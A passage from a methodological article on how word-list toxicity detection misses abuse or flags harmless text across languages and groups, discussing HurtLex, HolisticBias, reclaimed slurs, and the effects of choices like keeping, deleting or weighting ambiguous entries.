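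The reviewers found 8 such misses in 276 French sentences, 7 in 279 Basque sentences, 2 in 280 Traditional Chinese sentences and none in five other languages. Even a few misses matter because toxicity was rare. The list had flagged only 898 of the 472,991 French translations. If just a tenth of the French translations contained missed forms as often as the sample did, there would be about 1,400 misses, more than the number of flags. The list had flagged nothing in Traditional Chinese, so the two misses show that the detected rate of 0% was too low.

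Regional vocabulary is harder to cover, because most collections have one list per language. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labeled tweets in 15 African languages, gives the example of the Hausa word *aboki*, which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A single Hausa list either flags friendly northern messages or misses some southern insults, depending on whether it includes *aboki*.

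Widely spoken languages have the same problem. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes a system that rewrites toxic sentences in 15 languages. The system receives each sentence along with the toxic terms that a word list found in it. The system removed other insults from Spanish sentences but left *vale pico*, a vulgar South American expression for "worthless". Dang and D'Elia found only one missed regional term in the 150 Spanish sentences they reviewed, so the example illustrates how a miss happens but doesn't establish how common such misses are.

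Abusive words can also come from a different language than the rest of the text. Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, tested Perspective API on English-language tweets from seven countries. "Motherfucker, let it go!" scored 0.97 out of 1 for toxicity. The same sentence with *madarchod*, a Hindi equivalent common in English-language tweets from India, scored 0.10. Perspective is a classifier, but an English word list without *madarchod* would miss the sentence too. Such a list would undercount abuse in India relative to the United States.

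A list that covers general profanity well can still miss slurs against particular groups. For African languages, Muhammad and colleagues used lexicons from Hatebase and PeaceTech Lab, a conflict-prevention organization, and also asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words. They then contacted social media influencers, whose followers submitted more words through an anonymous form. This brought in people from a wider range of backgrounds than a small team of translators could. Coverage still varied, with 36 keywords for Swahili, 177 for Yoruba and 219 for isiXhosa.

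None of these studies measured how well lists cover slurs against Roma people or against lower castes in South Asia. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their own Indian reviewers may over-represent upper-caste and middle-class views. A local panel like that could approve a list that lacks the words used against lower castes.

New words appear faster than most lists change. One of the terms that Ghosh and colleagues found was "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists. A sentence containing it scored 0.18, while a version with "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71. Klein and Golbeck (2024), in *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities*, built a separate lexicon for "incels", an extremist community of misogynistic men, by analyzing the most frequent incel words on five of the most active forums between 2016 and 2023. A general list last updated in 2016 would miss later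 terms, so abuse of women could appear to decline over time when only the vocabulary had changed.

People also respell words to get past filters, as in "f@ck". The later Toxicity-200 translators could include such spellings but were not instructed to, and *No Language Left Behind* notes that no list can contain every variant. Dang and D'Elia recommend continually updating lexicons and adding software that recognizes substituted characters. The software is more general because it can catch spellings that nobody has listed.

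Character matching doesn't help with coded terms, which use ordinary words or numbers. The Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles* includes 109 and 110 as antisemitic signals referring to the number of countries that have supposedly expelled Jews. A list that included "109" would also flag prices, page numbers and street addresses. Decoding Antisemitism's *Decoding Hate* describes coded hate as clear to its audience but largely invisible to automated filters. If hostility toward one group is coded more often than hostility toward another, a word list will underestimate hostility toward the first group more.

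Some hateful texts contain neither a slur nor a coded term. In one Tigrinya tweet that Muhammad and colleagues classify as ethnic hate, the writer asks, in their translation, whether Tigrayans have no man like Bismarck, who unified Germany. Adding entries to the list can't fix this kind of miss, which may be more common for some groups than for others.

### When the word is on the list but the program misses it

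A program that looks for list entries between spaces or punctuation marks relies on them to show where words begin and end, but Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words. For Chinese, Burmese, Korean, Odia and Assamese, *No Language Left Behind* used SentencePiece, software that divides text into frequent sequences of characters, on both the sentences and the list entries before looking for matches.

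A list entry can fail to match because the software may divide a word differently depending on what surrounds it. Suppose English had no spaces. The software might split "idiot" on its own into "idi" and "ot", but split "anidiot" into "ani" and "diot". The entry for "idiot" would then not match "anidiot", even though the text contains the insult.

Words can also be hard to separate in languages that use spaces. Costa-jussà and colleagues could not do it reliably in Hindi or Bengali, probably because common text-processing software does not count some of these languages' vowel signs as letters and so cuts words in the middle. Splitting a listed word can hide it, which makes the language look less toxic than it is. A fragment can also match an entry by accident, which makes the language look more toxic.

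With speech, a program has to transcribe the recording before it can search for words on the list. *SeamlessM4T* reports that in tests of speech translation, the transcription software usually wrote the Catalan word *merda* ("shit") as *mereda*, which is not on the list. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) lists six misses in transcripts of translated speech, five involving the Catalan word *suïcida* ("suicidal") and one involving *imbè*, apparently a cut-off *imbècil*.

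These errors can make spoken output seem less toxic than written output from the same system. For translations of HolisticBias, the template dataset, *SeamlessM4T* found added toxicity in 0.19% of written translations and 0.13% of spoken ones. On FLEURS, the benchmark of general sentences, the figures for translations out of English were 0.21% and 0.16%. The developers suspect that transcription errors explain the difference, since they found similar toxic words in both kinds of output. However, the system supports fewer languages for speech output than for text, so the averages also cover different sets of languages.

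The share of toxic speech that goes undetected also varies by language. *Seamless* reports that transcribing speech and then applying a word list has a sensitivity of 31% for English, 3% for Arabic and 0% for Mandarin.

### Languages that drop out of the comparison

Researchers sometimes respond to bad lists by leaving languages out. Costa-jussà and colleagues started with 200 languages and dropped 36 of them.

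They removed 27 languages of South or Southeast Asia, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Thai, because their software could not separate the words. Another seven, including Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, caused problems in a separate analysis that linked each translated word to its source, so their removal is not evidence about their lists. Only two, Igbo and Pangasinan (a language of the Philippines), were removed because their lists had too many entries that are toxic only in some contexts. *SeamlessM4T* also excluded Igbo, as well as Burmese, Nepali and Assamese, because problems with segmentation and with the lists produced too many flags.

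Excluding a language with a broken list is better than publishing a meaningless rate for it, but it narrows what the results cover. The finding that added toxicity varied from 0% to 5% "across languages" does not apply to Hindi or Bengali, which have hundreds of millions of speakers. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that all six languages with detected rates above 2% use the Latin script, but with most South Asian scripts missing from the comparison, this is weak evidence that script is related to added toxicity.

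The upper end of that range also depends on the exclusions. Costa-jussà and colleagues removed every language with a detected rate above 5% because they attributed such rates to malformed lists. They were probably right in most cases, but the same rule would remove a language in which the system really did add insults to 6% of sentences, and keep one whose list wrongly flagged 4%. It would be fairer to exclude languages based on the quality of their lists, judged before anyone calculates the rates. Researchers could then report the results with and without the doubtful languages.

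Newer data may make some exclusions unnecessary. AfriHate contains about 5,000 labeled tweets in Igbo, roughly 3,800 of them hateful or abusive, which researchers could use to identify which entries in the Igbo list cause the problem. It also has almost 4,900 labeled tweets in Yoruba, one of the six languages with the highest detected rates in the 2022 study. These could help show whether the high Yoruba rate came from the translation system or from the list.

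### Testing coverage before use

The first check, which needs no labeled data, is to reduce every entry to its dictionary form, generate its common inflected forms and respellings, and see which ones the list lacks. A native speaker should review the additions, because a new form may be spelled the same as a harmless word. This check only finds missing forms of words that are already on the list. It also has to cover every language in the comparison, because completing the Czech list but not the Polish one would create a new difference between them.

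The next step is to mark which group each slur targets and count the listed slurs for each group. If a group has none, the list can catch abuse of that group only when the abuse also contains a general insult or profanity. Other counts are harder to interpret. Three common slurs may cover more abuse than thirty rare ones, so the counts alone can't show whether the list detects abuse of different groups equally well.

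Comparing the list with vocabularies made for particular communities can help find words it misses. Europeana's *DE BIAS Vocabulary EN*, a guide to offensive language in museum and archive records, draws on more than 100 glossaries and publications and on input from under-represented groups. Its stated focus is migration and colonial history, gender and sexual identity, and ethnic and ethno-religious identity, so someone comparing abuse of disabled people would know to look elsewhere. Cooper Hewitt's *Hate Speech Lexicons* describes PeaceTech Lab's lexicons for Cameroon and Yemen, which explain why particular words can provoke violence. The lab developed its lexicons partly through workshops and interviews with local communities.

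Another way to find missing words is to start from toxic texts. For some languages, including Hausa, Muhammad and colleagues asked the people labeling tweets to mark the words that made a tweet hateful or abusive. Any marked word that isn't on the list is a candidate. Ghosh and colleagues used software to find candidates that were unusually common in a country's toxic tweets compared with both its other tweets and toxic tweets from elsewhere. They then had local people rate 250 words per country, with five ratings for each word. The ratings matter because the software also picked out words like "muslims", which appear in abusive tweets but aren't abusive themselves.

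Measuring a list's sensitivity requires a labeled sample of toxic texts about each group. If a list flags 60 of 100 toxic texts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. For the difference between two groups with 100 toxic texts each, the margin is about 14 points, so flag rates of 60% for one group and 50% for the other could be due to chance. With 400 toxic texts per group, that margin falls to about 7 points.

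If 1% of texts are toxic, finding 100 toxic ones in a random sample means reading about 10,000. Researchers therefore often use keywords to find texts that are likely to be toxic. Muhammad and colleagues did this for AfriHate and acknowledge that it biases the selection. Texts with well-known toxic words are over-represented, so a list containing those words looks more sensitive than it is. Testing a Hatebase list on AfriHate would be partly circular, because Hatebase supplied some of the keywords.

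Even a large collection may have too few examples for some groups. In eight of AfriHate's 15 languages, no hateful tweet targets disability, so the collection can't show whether a list in those languages catches abuse of disabled people.

The data behind Dang and D'Elia's system can also be used to test lists for comparisons between languages. For each of nine languages, including Amharic, Hindi and Ukrainian, it has 400 toxic sentences, each paired with a neutral version written by a person. The share of toxic sentences that a list flags estimates its sensitivity, and the share of neutral ones it flags estimates its false positive rate on similar topics. Both estimates will probably be too favorable. The task covers only explicit toxicity, so the toxic sentences contain offensive words, and the people who wrote the neutral versions tried to avoid such words.

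Whichever sample they use, researchers should read the texts that the list missed and sort them by cause. Missing word forms and regional terms are candidates for new entries, but a longer list won't help with hateful sentences made of ordinary words. After adding entries, researchers should test the list again on texts that weren't used to choose them, because the new entries will match the first sample by design.

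The last check is to run each list over a text that exists in every language, such as the Bible. *No Language Left Behind* subtracted the flag rates of Bible translations from its results. If one list flags far more verses than another, either its entries have more harmless uses or the program is splitting the text into words incorrectly.

The Bible contains no modern slurs, so it can't show whether a list catches modern abuse. A list with no slurs against gay people could pass this check. Bible translations also differ in age and style. The King James Bible often has "ass" where many newer English translations have "donkey", so the flag rate of an English list depends on the edition. Translators for Toxicity-200 were instructed to avoid archaic word forms, which could mean fewer matches in languages whose only Bible is an old one.

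FLORES-200 is a useful second text because it also contains almost no abuse and its vocabulary is closer to modern prose. Translated abusive comments do test whether a list misses abuse, but translation errors affect the result.

A common text also has to be available in every language being compared. Where no Bible was available, *No Language Left Behind* left the rate uncorrected and showed it in the same chart as the corrected rates, so a language could appear more toxic than another only because nothing had been subtracted from its rate.

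## Deciding what to do with words that have harmless senses

Longer word lists catch more abuse, but many of the added words also have harmless uses. Anyone comparing groups has to decide whether to keep each of these words, delete it or treat it in some other way. The choice depends on why the harmless matches happen and whether they are equally common in texts about each group.

### Why a listed word can be harmless

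Some harmless matches are homographs, unrelated words that share a spelling. For *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) collected Reddit comments containing the f-slur (for gay men), the n-slur (for Black people) or the t-slur (for transgender people). Some comments with the t-slur were about cars, where the word is short for "transmission", or skateboarding, where it is short for "transition". The f-slur is also the name of a British meatball.

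Homographs also occur across languages, as when a search for French vulgarities matched the German *bitte*. Sorting texts by language before searching removes most of these matches, but some remain because people mix languages and translation systems leave some words untranslated.

Many names of animals and body parts are polysemous, meaning that they have several related senses. The Spanish *simio* ("ape") is a racist insult when applied to a person but an ordinary word in an article about zoos. "Bitch" can be a word for a female dog, an insult or a verb meaning "to complain". Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked women to judge posts containing the word, and some had trouble with a post about an actual dog.

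Chance and colleagues distinguish two forms of reclaimed use. In *pride reclamation*, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as with "queer". In *insular reclamation*, members use the word with each other as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group. Whether a sentence is friendly or abusive can therefore depend on who wrote it.

People also quote and discuss slurs. Kurrek and colleagues identify several such uses, including counter-speech ("that word is a slur, please don't use it"), direct quotation and recollections of being called the slur. The slur keeps its derogatory force, but the writer isn't using it to insult anyone. These matches can be especially misleading in a comparison between groups, because a group that suffers a lot of abuse probably also talks about it a lot, and a word list would count both the abuse and the complaints about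 it.

The evidence needed to recognize a harmless use depends on the kind of use. A nearby word such as "gearbox" is usually enough to identify a homograph, and quotation marks may reveal a quotation. Recognizing reclaimed use can require knowing who wrote the sentence, which the text may not show.

### Matches that the software creates

Some matches are harmless because a program that looks for an entry anywhere in the text also finds obscene strings inside longer, innocent words. This is the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town whose residents could not create AOL accounts in 1996 because the town's name contains an obscene word. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a 2020 report in *The Guardian* that Twitter's anti-pornography filter had kept the name of Dominic Cummings, a British government adviser, out of the site's trending topics. Misspellings of his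 name trended instead.

Research software has the same problem. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) used published lexicons to find the toxic parts of online comments. Their program flagged "ho" and "lame" in the phrase "somehow blame". Errors of this kind made up an estimated 31.1% of one lexicon's errors on news comments, but only 5.5% of a smaller lexicon's errors on posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network.

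Matching only whole words prevents these errors, but it misses unlisted forms such as "stupidity". It misses more in languages such as German that write compounds as one word, because a compound insult may contain a listed word that whole-word matching can't detect. But searching for substrings creates false matches in German too. For example, *Staatsexamen* ("state examination") contains "sex". Using the same rule for every language therefore doesn't make the errors equal.

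Whole-word matching also fails when the software splits words into fragments. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* warns that this could cause a match for "ass" in "assigned". Some place names are also spelled the same as offensive words. In January 2021, Facebook apologized for muting and banning users after its system mistook references to Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon, for misogyny. A list of exceptions can fix known cases, but someone has to notice each one first.

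Most programs convert text to lower case so that they can match an insult at the start of a sentence or in capitals. This makes names such as "Dick" and "Gay" look the same as ordinary words. In 2008 an automatic substitution on an American news site changed the name of the sprinter Tyson Gay to "Tyson Homosexual". In a check of Catalan translations, the only false alarm among 232 flags came from *Pet*, which the program matched to the Catalan *pet* ("fart").

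Removing accents can also change one word into another. The Spanish *año* means "year", but without its tilde it becomes *ano*, "anus". A program that removes accents would flag birthdays and dates if the list contains *ano*. However, people often leave out accents when they type quickly, so a program that requires them misses *imbecil* written for *imbécil*. It is better to leave the text alone and add unaccented spellings to the list one at a time, except where that spelling is a different word. This matters when comparing English with other languages, because English has few accents and so gains few false matches when a program removes them.

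### HurtLex and the senses that translation adds

Translating a list can introduce ambiguity that the original didn't have, as happened with HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful words in 53 languages. To build it, Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018) started from more than 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had collected for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. Besides slurs, De Mauro deliberately included words that express stereotypes and neutral words that people can turn into insults, for example through metaphor.

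The collection has 17 categories. Seven concern negative stereotypes: ethnic slurs, places of origin, occupations, physical disabilities, cognitive disabilities, moral failings, and social or economic disadvantage. Another six cover plants, animals, male genitalia, female genitalia, prostitution, and homosexuality. The last four are general derogatory words, descriptive words with possible negative connotations, crime and immoral behavior, and the seven deadly sins.

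The team removed duplicates and ten words that are hurtful only as part of an idiom, such as *coccodrillo* in "crocodile tears", which left 1,072 words. The team then looked up each one in BabelNet, a dictionary and network of concepts that lists a word's senses and the words for each sense in other languages.

Translating every sense would have produced absurd results. The Italian *finocchio* is an offensive term for a gay man, but it also means "fennel" and is the name of a station on the Rome metro. Human annotators therefore sorted the senses before translation. They first labeled each sense as offensive, neutral or not offensive, and two experts agreed on 87.6% of a sample of 200 senses. The team then split the neutral class into senses that are not literally pejorative but that people use as insults, and senses with a negative connotation, such as the main senses of "criminal". With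 four classes, two other experts agreed on only 61% of the senses. They disagreed most often over whether a sense was harmless or a potential metaphorical insult, which accounted for 43% of the disagreements.

The team published two versions. The *conservative* version contains only translations of offensive senses, and the *inclusive* version adds the two intermediate classes. Translation causes the most trouble in these added classes, because a metaphor in one language may not exist in another. For example, the Italian word *finocchio* means "fennel" but can also be an insult. If annotators put the vegetable sense in the class of metaphorical insults, the inclusive English list gains the word "fennel", which is not an insult in English.

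Schouten and colleagues tested both versions in English. The table shows the share of toxic characters that each version found in toxic texts, and the share of harmless texts in which it flagged nothing.

| | Toxic characters found | Harmless texts left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from Twitter and Gab, conservative | 39.5% | 14.2% |
| Posts from Twitter and Gab, inclusive | 56.5% | 2.7% |
| News comments, conservative | 72.2% | 20.0% |
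| News comments, inclusive | 76.6% | 6.3% |

On the news comments, the inclusive version found slightly more of the toxic text than the conservative version, but it flagged almost 94% of harmless comments. Even the conservative version flagged 80% of them. Ambiguous senses caused only some of these errors, because the program also matched listed words inside longer words. Searching for whole words would probably produce far fewer false positives, but anyone using HurtLex should measure its false positive rate before comparing groups.

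Bassignana and colleagues also searched for HurtLex words in 6,008 Italian tweets, which other researchers had selected with keywords about immigration and ethnic minorities. They describe the results as percentages of messages, but these are probably percentages of matches, because the figures for the 17 categories add up to almost exactly 100%.

| Category | Share of De Mauro's words | Share of matches in the tweets |
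|---|---|---|
| Crime and immoral behavior | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Descriptive words with possible negative connotations | 7.3% | 23.3% |
| General derogatory words | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| Ethnic slurs | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Animals | 9.9% | 2.1% |

Words about crime produced more than six times as many matches as ethnic slurs. Some, such as *ladro* ("thief") and *terrorismo*, became less frequent as the tweets became more aggressive or hateful, while *bastardo* became more frequent as tweets became more offensive. Counting HurtLex matches would therefore largely measure how often people discuss immigrants and crime together, not how often they insult immigrants. Comparing that count with the count for a group that rarely appears in crime news would be unfair.

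HurtLex works better as one source of information among several. A team from the University of Turin gave selected HurtLex categories to a classifier that learned from labeled examples how much weight to give each one. The classifier had the best results in a 2018 competition on identifying misogynistic tweets in English and Spanish. HONEST, a test that scores language models' completions of templates, instead uses HurtLex to determine which completions are hurtful.

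### What individual entries contribute

A list's overall precision doesn't show how much its entries differ. *MuTox* found that in Spanish, as in English, strong profanities were much more reliable than mild insults. Of the 187 listed Spanish words that appeared in the data, 110 had a precision above 40%. The least precise were mild words such as *tonto* ("silly") and *maldito* ("damned"), and the most precise included *mierda* ("shit") and variants of *joder* ("fuck").

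In English, variants of "fuck" and "shit" alone matched more than 15% of all toxic utterances. The whole list matched about 31% in the test data, so these two families of words accounted for roughly half of the toxic utterances it caught. Slurs had high precision but matched few utterances because they were rare. Deleting the mild insults would remove many false alarms, but the remaining list would mostly measure swearing, so a group whose members or critics swear more would seem to attract more toxicity.

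These figures probably overstate precision in ordinary speech, because the researchers used a toxicity classifier to choose which utterances people would label, and 16% of the English ones were toxic. Precision also depends on how toxicity is defined. The researchers told annotators not to count language like "school sucks!" as toxic, because it isn't directed at people. By that standard, flagging "stupid" in a complaint about a film is a false alarm, but it would be correct for a list meant to detect any rude language.

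Precision also varies by language. In the test data, 43% of the German sentences the list flagged were toxic, compared with 7% in Persian and 4% in Hebrew. Errors in transcribing the speech may have contributed. The sample included at most 200 sentences chosen for any single entry, so very common ambiguous words affected these figures less than they would in unselected text.

In an audit reported in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time*, native speakers checked Spanish translations of template sentences and found that 30 of the word list's 856 flags were wrong. They judged that *vegas*, *rule*, *orto* and *perico*, among others, should never count as toxic, and that *cachondo* (roughly "horny", or "funny" in some uses) was toxic only in some contexts. The judgment about *orto* depends on the region, since it is a vulgar word for the backside in Argentina.

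The researchers then made the translation system avoid any listed word it had added. The number of flags fell to 63, of which four were wrong: *simias*, *simios*, *cachondo* and *vegas*. But the checkers also found 17 toxic translations that the list had missed, 16 of them containing *burro* ("donkey") used as an insult, so the true total was 76. A Catalan example suggests how some of these misses arose. The system first translated "hunky grandma" as *àvia idiota* ("idiot grandma") and then, with *idiota* forbidden, as the equally insulting *àvia burra* ("donkey grandma"). If developers reduce toxicity by avoiding the listed words and then measure it with the same list, an insult left off the list because it also names an animal can make the system look better than it is.

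A word list can have low precision even when its words are unambiguous. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase and asked people to label a random sample. A majority of each tweet's labelers chose hate speech for only 5% of the 24,802 tweets, and all of them did for 1.3%. The majority judged 76% to be offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% to be neither. The same matches have a precision of 5% for hate speech and about 80% for offensive language. A researcher who reports matches from a hate speech lexicon as "hate speech" could overstate its frequency about twentyfold, even if almost every match uses the listed word in its vulgar sense.

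Kurrek and colleagues separated the uses of slurs in more detail. Two people labeled each of 39,811 comments, and the researchers settled disagreements.

| Use of the slur | Comments | Share | Labelers had disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% | 9.0% |
| Quotation, discussion, counter-speech and similar | 16,729 | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1.4% | 68.0% |

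Quotation and discussion produced far more harmless matches than homonyms and reclaimed use combined. These shares don't show how often each use occurs naturally, because the researchers deliberately included communities that support the targeted groups as well as hostile and general ones. Random sampling would have captured fewer of the less common uses.

The proportion of derogatory comments also varied by slur, from about 59% of those with the f-slur or the t-slur to 38% of those with the n-slur. Counting every match as abuse would overstate abuse involving the n-slur by a factor of about 2.6 and abuse involving the others by about 1.7, so the n-slur would look more common as an insult, relative to the others, than it was. Homonyms were a problem almost only for the t-slur, where they made up about 14% of comments. A program that used this slur to identify the targeted group would count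 comments about vehicle gearboxes as abuse of transgender people.

### Keeping and deleting can give the same wrong answer

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. An ambiguous entry in the word list appears in 100 sentences about each group. It is harmless in 70 of the sentences about group A and in 20 of those about group B. The rest of the list correctly flags another 100 toxic sentences per group, and there are no other toxic sentences. Group A then has 130 toxic sentences, or 1.3%, and group B has 180, or 1.8%.

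Keeping the entry gives both groups a detected rate of 2%. Deleting it gives both a rate of 1%. Both choices hide a real difference between the groups. The table shows these results and those of some alternatives.

| Treatment of the ambiguous entry | Count for A | Count for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 130 | 180 | 50 |
| Keep it | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Delete it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Use a longer phrase that finds half the toxic uses and no harmless ones | 115 | 140 | 25 |
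| Count it only alongside another entry | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Weight it by its overall precision, 55% | 155 | 155 | 0 |
| Weight it by its precision for each group, 30% and 80% | 130 | 180 | 50 |
| Judge each use in context, with 90% accuracy | 134 | 174 | 40 |

Keeping an entry distorts the gap when its harmless uses are more common in sentences about one group (here 70 against 20), and deleting it distorts the gap when its toxic uses are (here 30 against 80). If the entry had been toxic in 30 sentences about each group, deleting it would have lowered both rates but left the difference between them correct. The decision therefore requires an estimate of how often the entry is harmless and how often it is toxic in each group's texts, not just a single precision figure.

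In this example, the comparison gives the same wrong result with and without the entry, so agreement between the two runs doesn't show that the result is right. The two runs do show that each group's rate is between 1% and 2%, but group B could still be anywhere from one percentage point less toxic than group A to one percentage point more toxic.

**Longer phrases.** Replacing "prick" with "you prick" removes medical uses and keeps the list transparent. But it misses "that prick" and "what a prick", and languages with many word endings need many more phrases to cover the same insults. Even a phrase with no false alarms shrinks the gap, as the table shows. If writers insult one group directly and talk about another in the third person, "you prick" will also find a larger share of the abuse aimed at the first group.

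A program can **require a second listed word** before it counts an ambiguous one. In the table, this is no better than deleting the ambiguous word, because that word never appears with another listed word. In real texts, a second slur is a useful but weak sign of abuse. Chance and colleagues studied 300 posts, 25 of which contained more than one of the study's three slurs. Annotators judged these 25 posts derogatory 75.1% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the whole collection. Some posts that repeated slurs were quotations or reclaimed uses, and these were among the posts on which the classifier Perspective API disagreed most with the annotators. Applying the rule to the whole list would reduce sensitivity much more, as it did in the translated-comments test.

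Instead of counting each match as one toxic text, a researcher can **weight** it by the probability that the text is toxic. A match for an entry with 80% precision then adds 0.8 to the count. Weak entries still contribute, but less than strong ones. But using the same weight for both groups reproduces the original error at a smaller scale or, as in the table, hides the gap completely. Group-specific weights work if people have labeled enough matches about each group in the same kind of text. Weights from Twitter may be wrong for news articles, where a slur is more likely to appear in a quotation.

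Reading each match in context is the only option in the table that tries to separate harmless and toxic uses one by one. If it is equally accurate for both groups, it preserves most of the gap. But it might recognize only 40% of the harmless uses about group A, perhaps because many are reclaimed slurs, while the other accuracy figures stay at 90%. The counts then become 169 and 174, and almost all of the difference disappears again.

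### Reclaimed slurs and judgment in context

*Word sense disambiguation* means working out which sense a word has from its context. For slurs, the context has to include more than the neighboring words. Kurrek and colleagues reviewed 100 comments labeled derogatory from a forum where transgender people parody discussions of transgender topics. After reading each author's history and the rest of the conversation, they changed 44 of the labels. Their main corpus, which people labeled without this information, therefore probably contains more reclaimed uses than the 553 in the table above.

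Chance and colleagues investigated whether members of the targeted groups agree about such cases. They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs ("bitch", the f-slur and the n-slur) and recruited women, LGBTQ people and Black people to judge the slur aimed at their group. The annotators often disagreed about whether a use was reclaimed. Their agreement was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the f-slur and −0.03 for the n-slur, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through AI research communities, so it can't show what each wider group thinks. Still, the disagreement shows that labels from a few group members aren't necessarily reliable.

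Part of the disagreement comes from missing information about the author. The annotators therefore judged twice whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then supposing that the author didn't. The researchers compared the share of annotators who said yes with the score from Perspective. For the n-slur, Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' judgments if the author was not Black (an average difference of 0.14) than if the author was Black (0.42), and no post with the word scored below 0.40. For "bitch", the differences were 0.18 for authors in the group and 0.22 for others, so this pattern did not appear. A comparison of authors based on these scores would probably overstate toxicity among Black writers who use the n-slur with each other.

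In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same 300 posts to four general language models and four systems built for moderation. The general models labelled the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers converted the moderation systems' outputs to the same two labels where necessary. Across the three slurs together, agreement with the majority view of the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two of the systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the instructions.

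WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, which may explain some of its errors.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. A statement that reclaimed language is allowed lowered the probability of a violation estimated by ShieldGemma, a moderation system from Google, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This made the system less likely to flag harmless posts but also more likely to miss abuse.

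These results don't show what language models can do now, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and far more capable ones have appeared since. The labels also limit how well any system could score. The systems agreed least with the majority of annotators about the n-slur, and Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. But the annotators also agreed least with each other about the n-slur, and no more than would be expected by chance. Both kinds of agreement were highest for "bitch". Some of the apparent difference between communities may therefore come from unreliable labels, and a new model could score low on the n-slur even if it read the posts as carefully as a person.

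Another approach is to estimate who the author is. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system for a competition on detecting reclaimed slurs. A language model estimates from a tweet and the user's profile how likely the user is to belong to the LGBTQ community, and a second model is trained to predict that estimate. The system combines the second model's learned features with those of a hate speech model. This adds information that a sentence alone often lacks, but it requires guessing people's sexual orientation or gender identity. Someone who doesn't mention their identity in their profile may look like an outsider, so the system may be more likely to treat their reclaimed slurs as abuse.

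When comparing groups, it may be safer not to settle on one assumption about the author's identity. Annotators can judge each post under both assumptions, as they did for Chance and colleagues, and a researcher can then report two rates for each group of authors. If the groups rank differently under the two assumptions, the researcher can't tell from the texts alone which group's writing is more toxic.

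## Using sentence templates without multiplying one error

With templates, sentences about different groups can be identical except for the words that name the group, which is rarely true of natural text. But because templates repeat the same wording, one bad translation or one ambiguous entry in the word list can cause hundreds of sentences to be flagged.

### How HolisticBias builds its sentences

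*I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes how they made HolisticBias, the dataset behind the 2022 translation study. They collected 594 descriptors, wrote 26 templates and chose 30 nouns for people. Ten of the nouns are female ("grandma"), 11 are male ("bro") and nine are neither ("veteran"). A program then combines descriptors, nouns and templates into sentences. For example, "handicapped", "grandma" and the template "I hate [plural noun phrase]." produce "I hate handicapped grandmas."

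Each descriptor therefore appears in about 26 × 30 = 780 sentences. A few descriptors, such as "lesbian", go only with nouns of one gender, so the total is 459,758 sentences rather than 463,320. Costa-jussà and colleagues used a slightly larger set of 472,991.

Smith and colleagues wrote an initial list of descriptors and added related words that software suggested. More than two dozen other people, including members of some of the communities described, then gave feedback and proposed more terms. The list includes outdated terms such as "handicapped", because people still use them, but leaves out outright slurs, which a blocklist could catch. It covers only US English.

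Costa-jussà and colleagues translated the sentences into 164 languages with the 3.3-billion-parameter system from *No Language Left Behind* and searched the output for listed words. The average detected rate was 0.36%. They reported these axes as the highest:

| Axis | Detected rate, all languages | Descriptors in the published list |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 3.0% | 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 1.5% | 17 |
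| Gender and sex | 0.7% | about 45 |
| Ability | 0.4% | about 65 |

The first row of this table names no group, and the rates for the smaller axes depend on very few words, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the groups that the system insults most.

### Nonsense words as a control

Smith and colleagues included eight supposedly meaningless words, such as "blicket" and "coodle", to see how models handle words they don't know. The detected rate for these words was twice the rate for sexual orientation, even though no system can have learned a prejudice against "blicket parents". A high rate in this test is therefore not enough to show prejudice against a group.

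The control is imperfect because some of its words have meanings. "Doff", "tannin" and "fitch" are in English dictionaries, and Costa-jussà and colleagues found that some words on the axis have slang or toxic senses. "Doff" also resembles *dof*, South African slang for "stupid". It had an unusually high rate of detected toxicity with the main system but not with a smaller version, perhaps because the larger system had learned enough slang to treat "doff" as a misspelling. With only eight words on the axis, one word flagged in a quarter of its sentences would be enough to produce the whole 3.0%.

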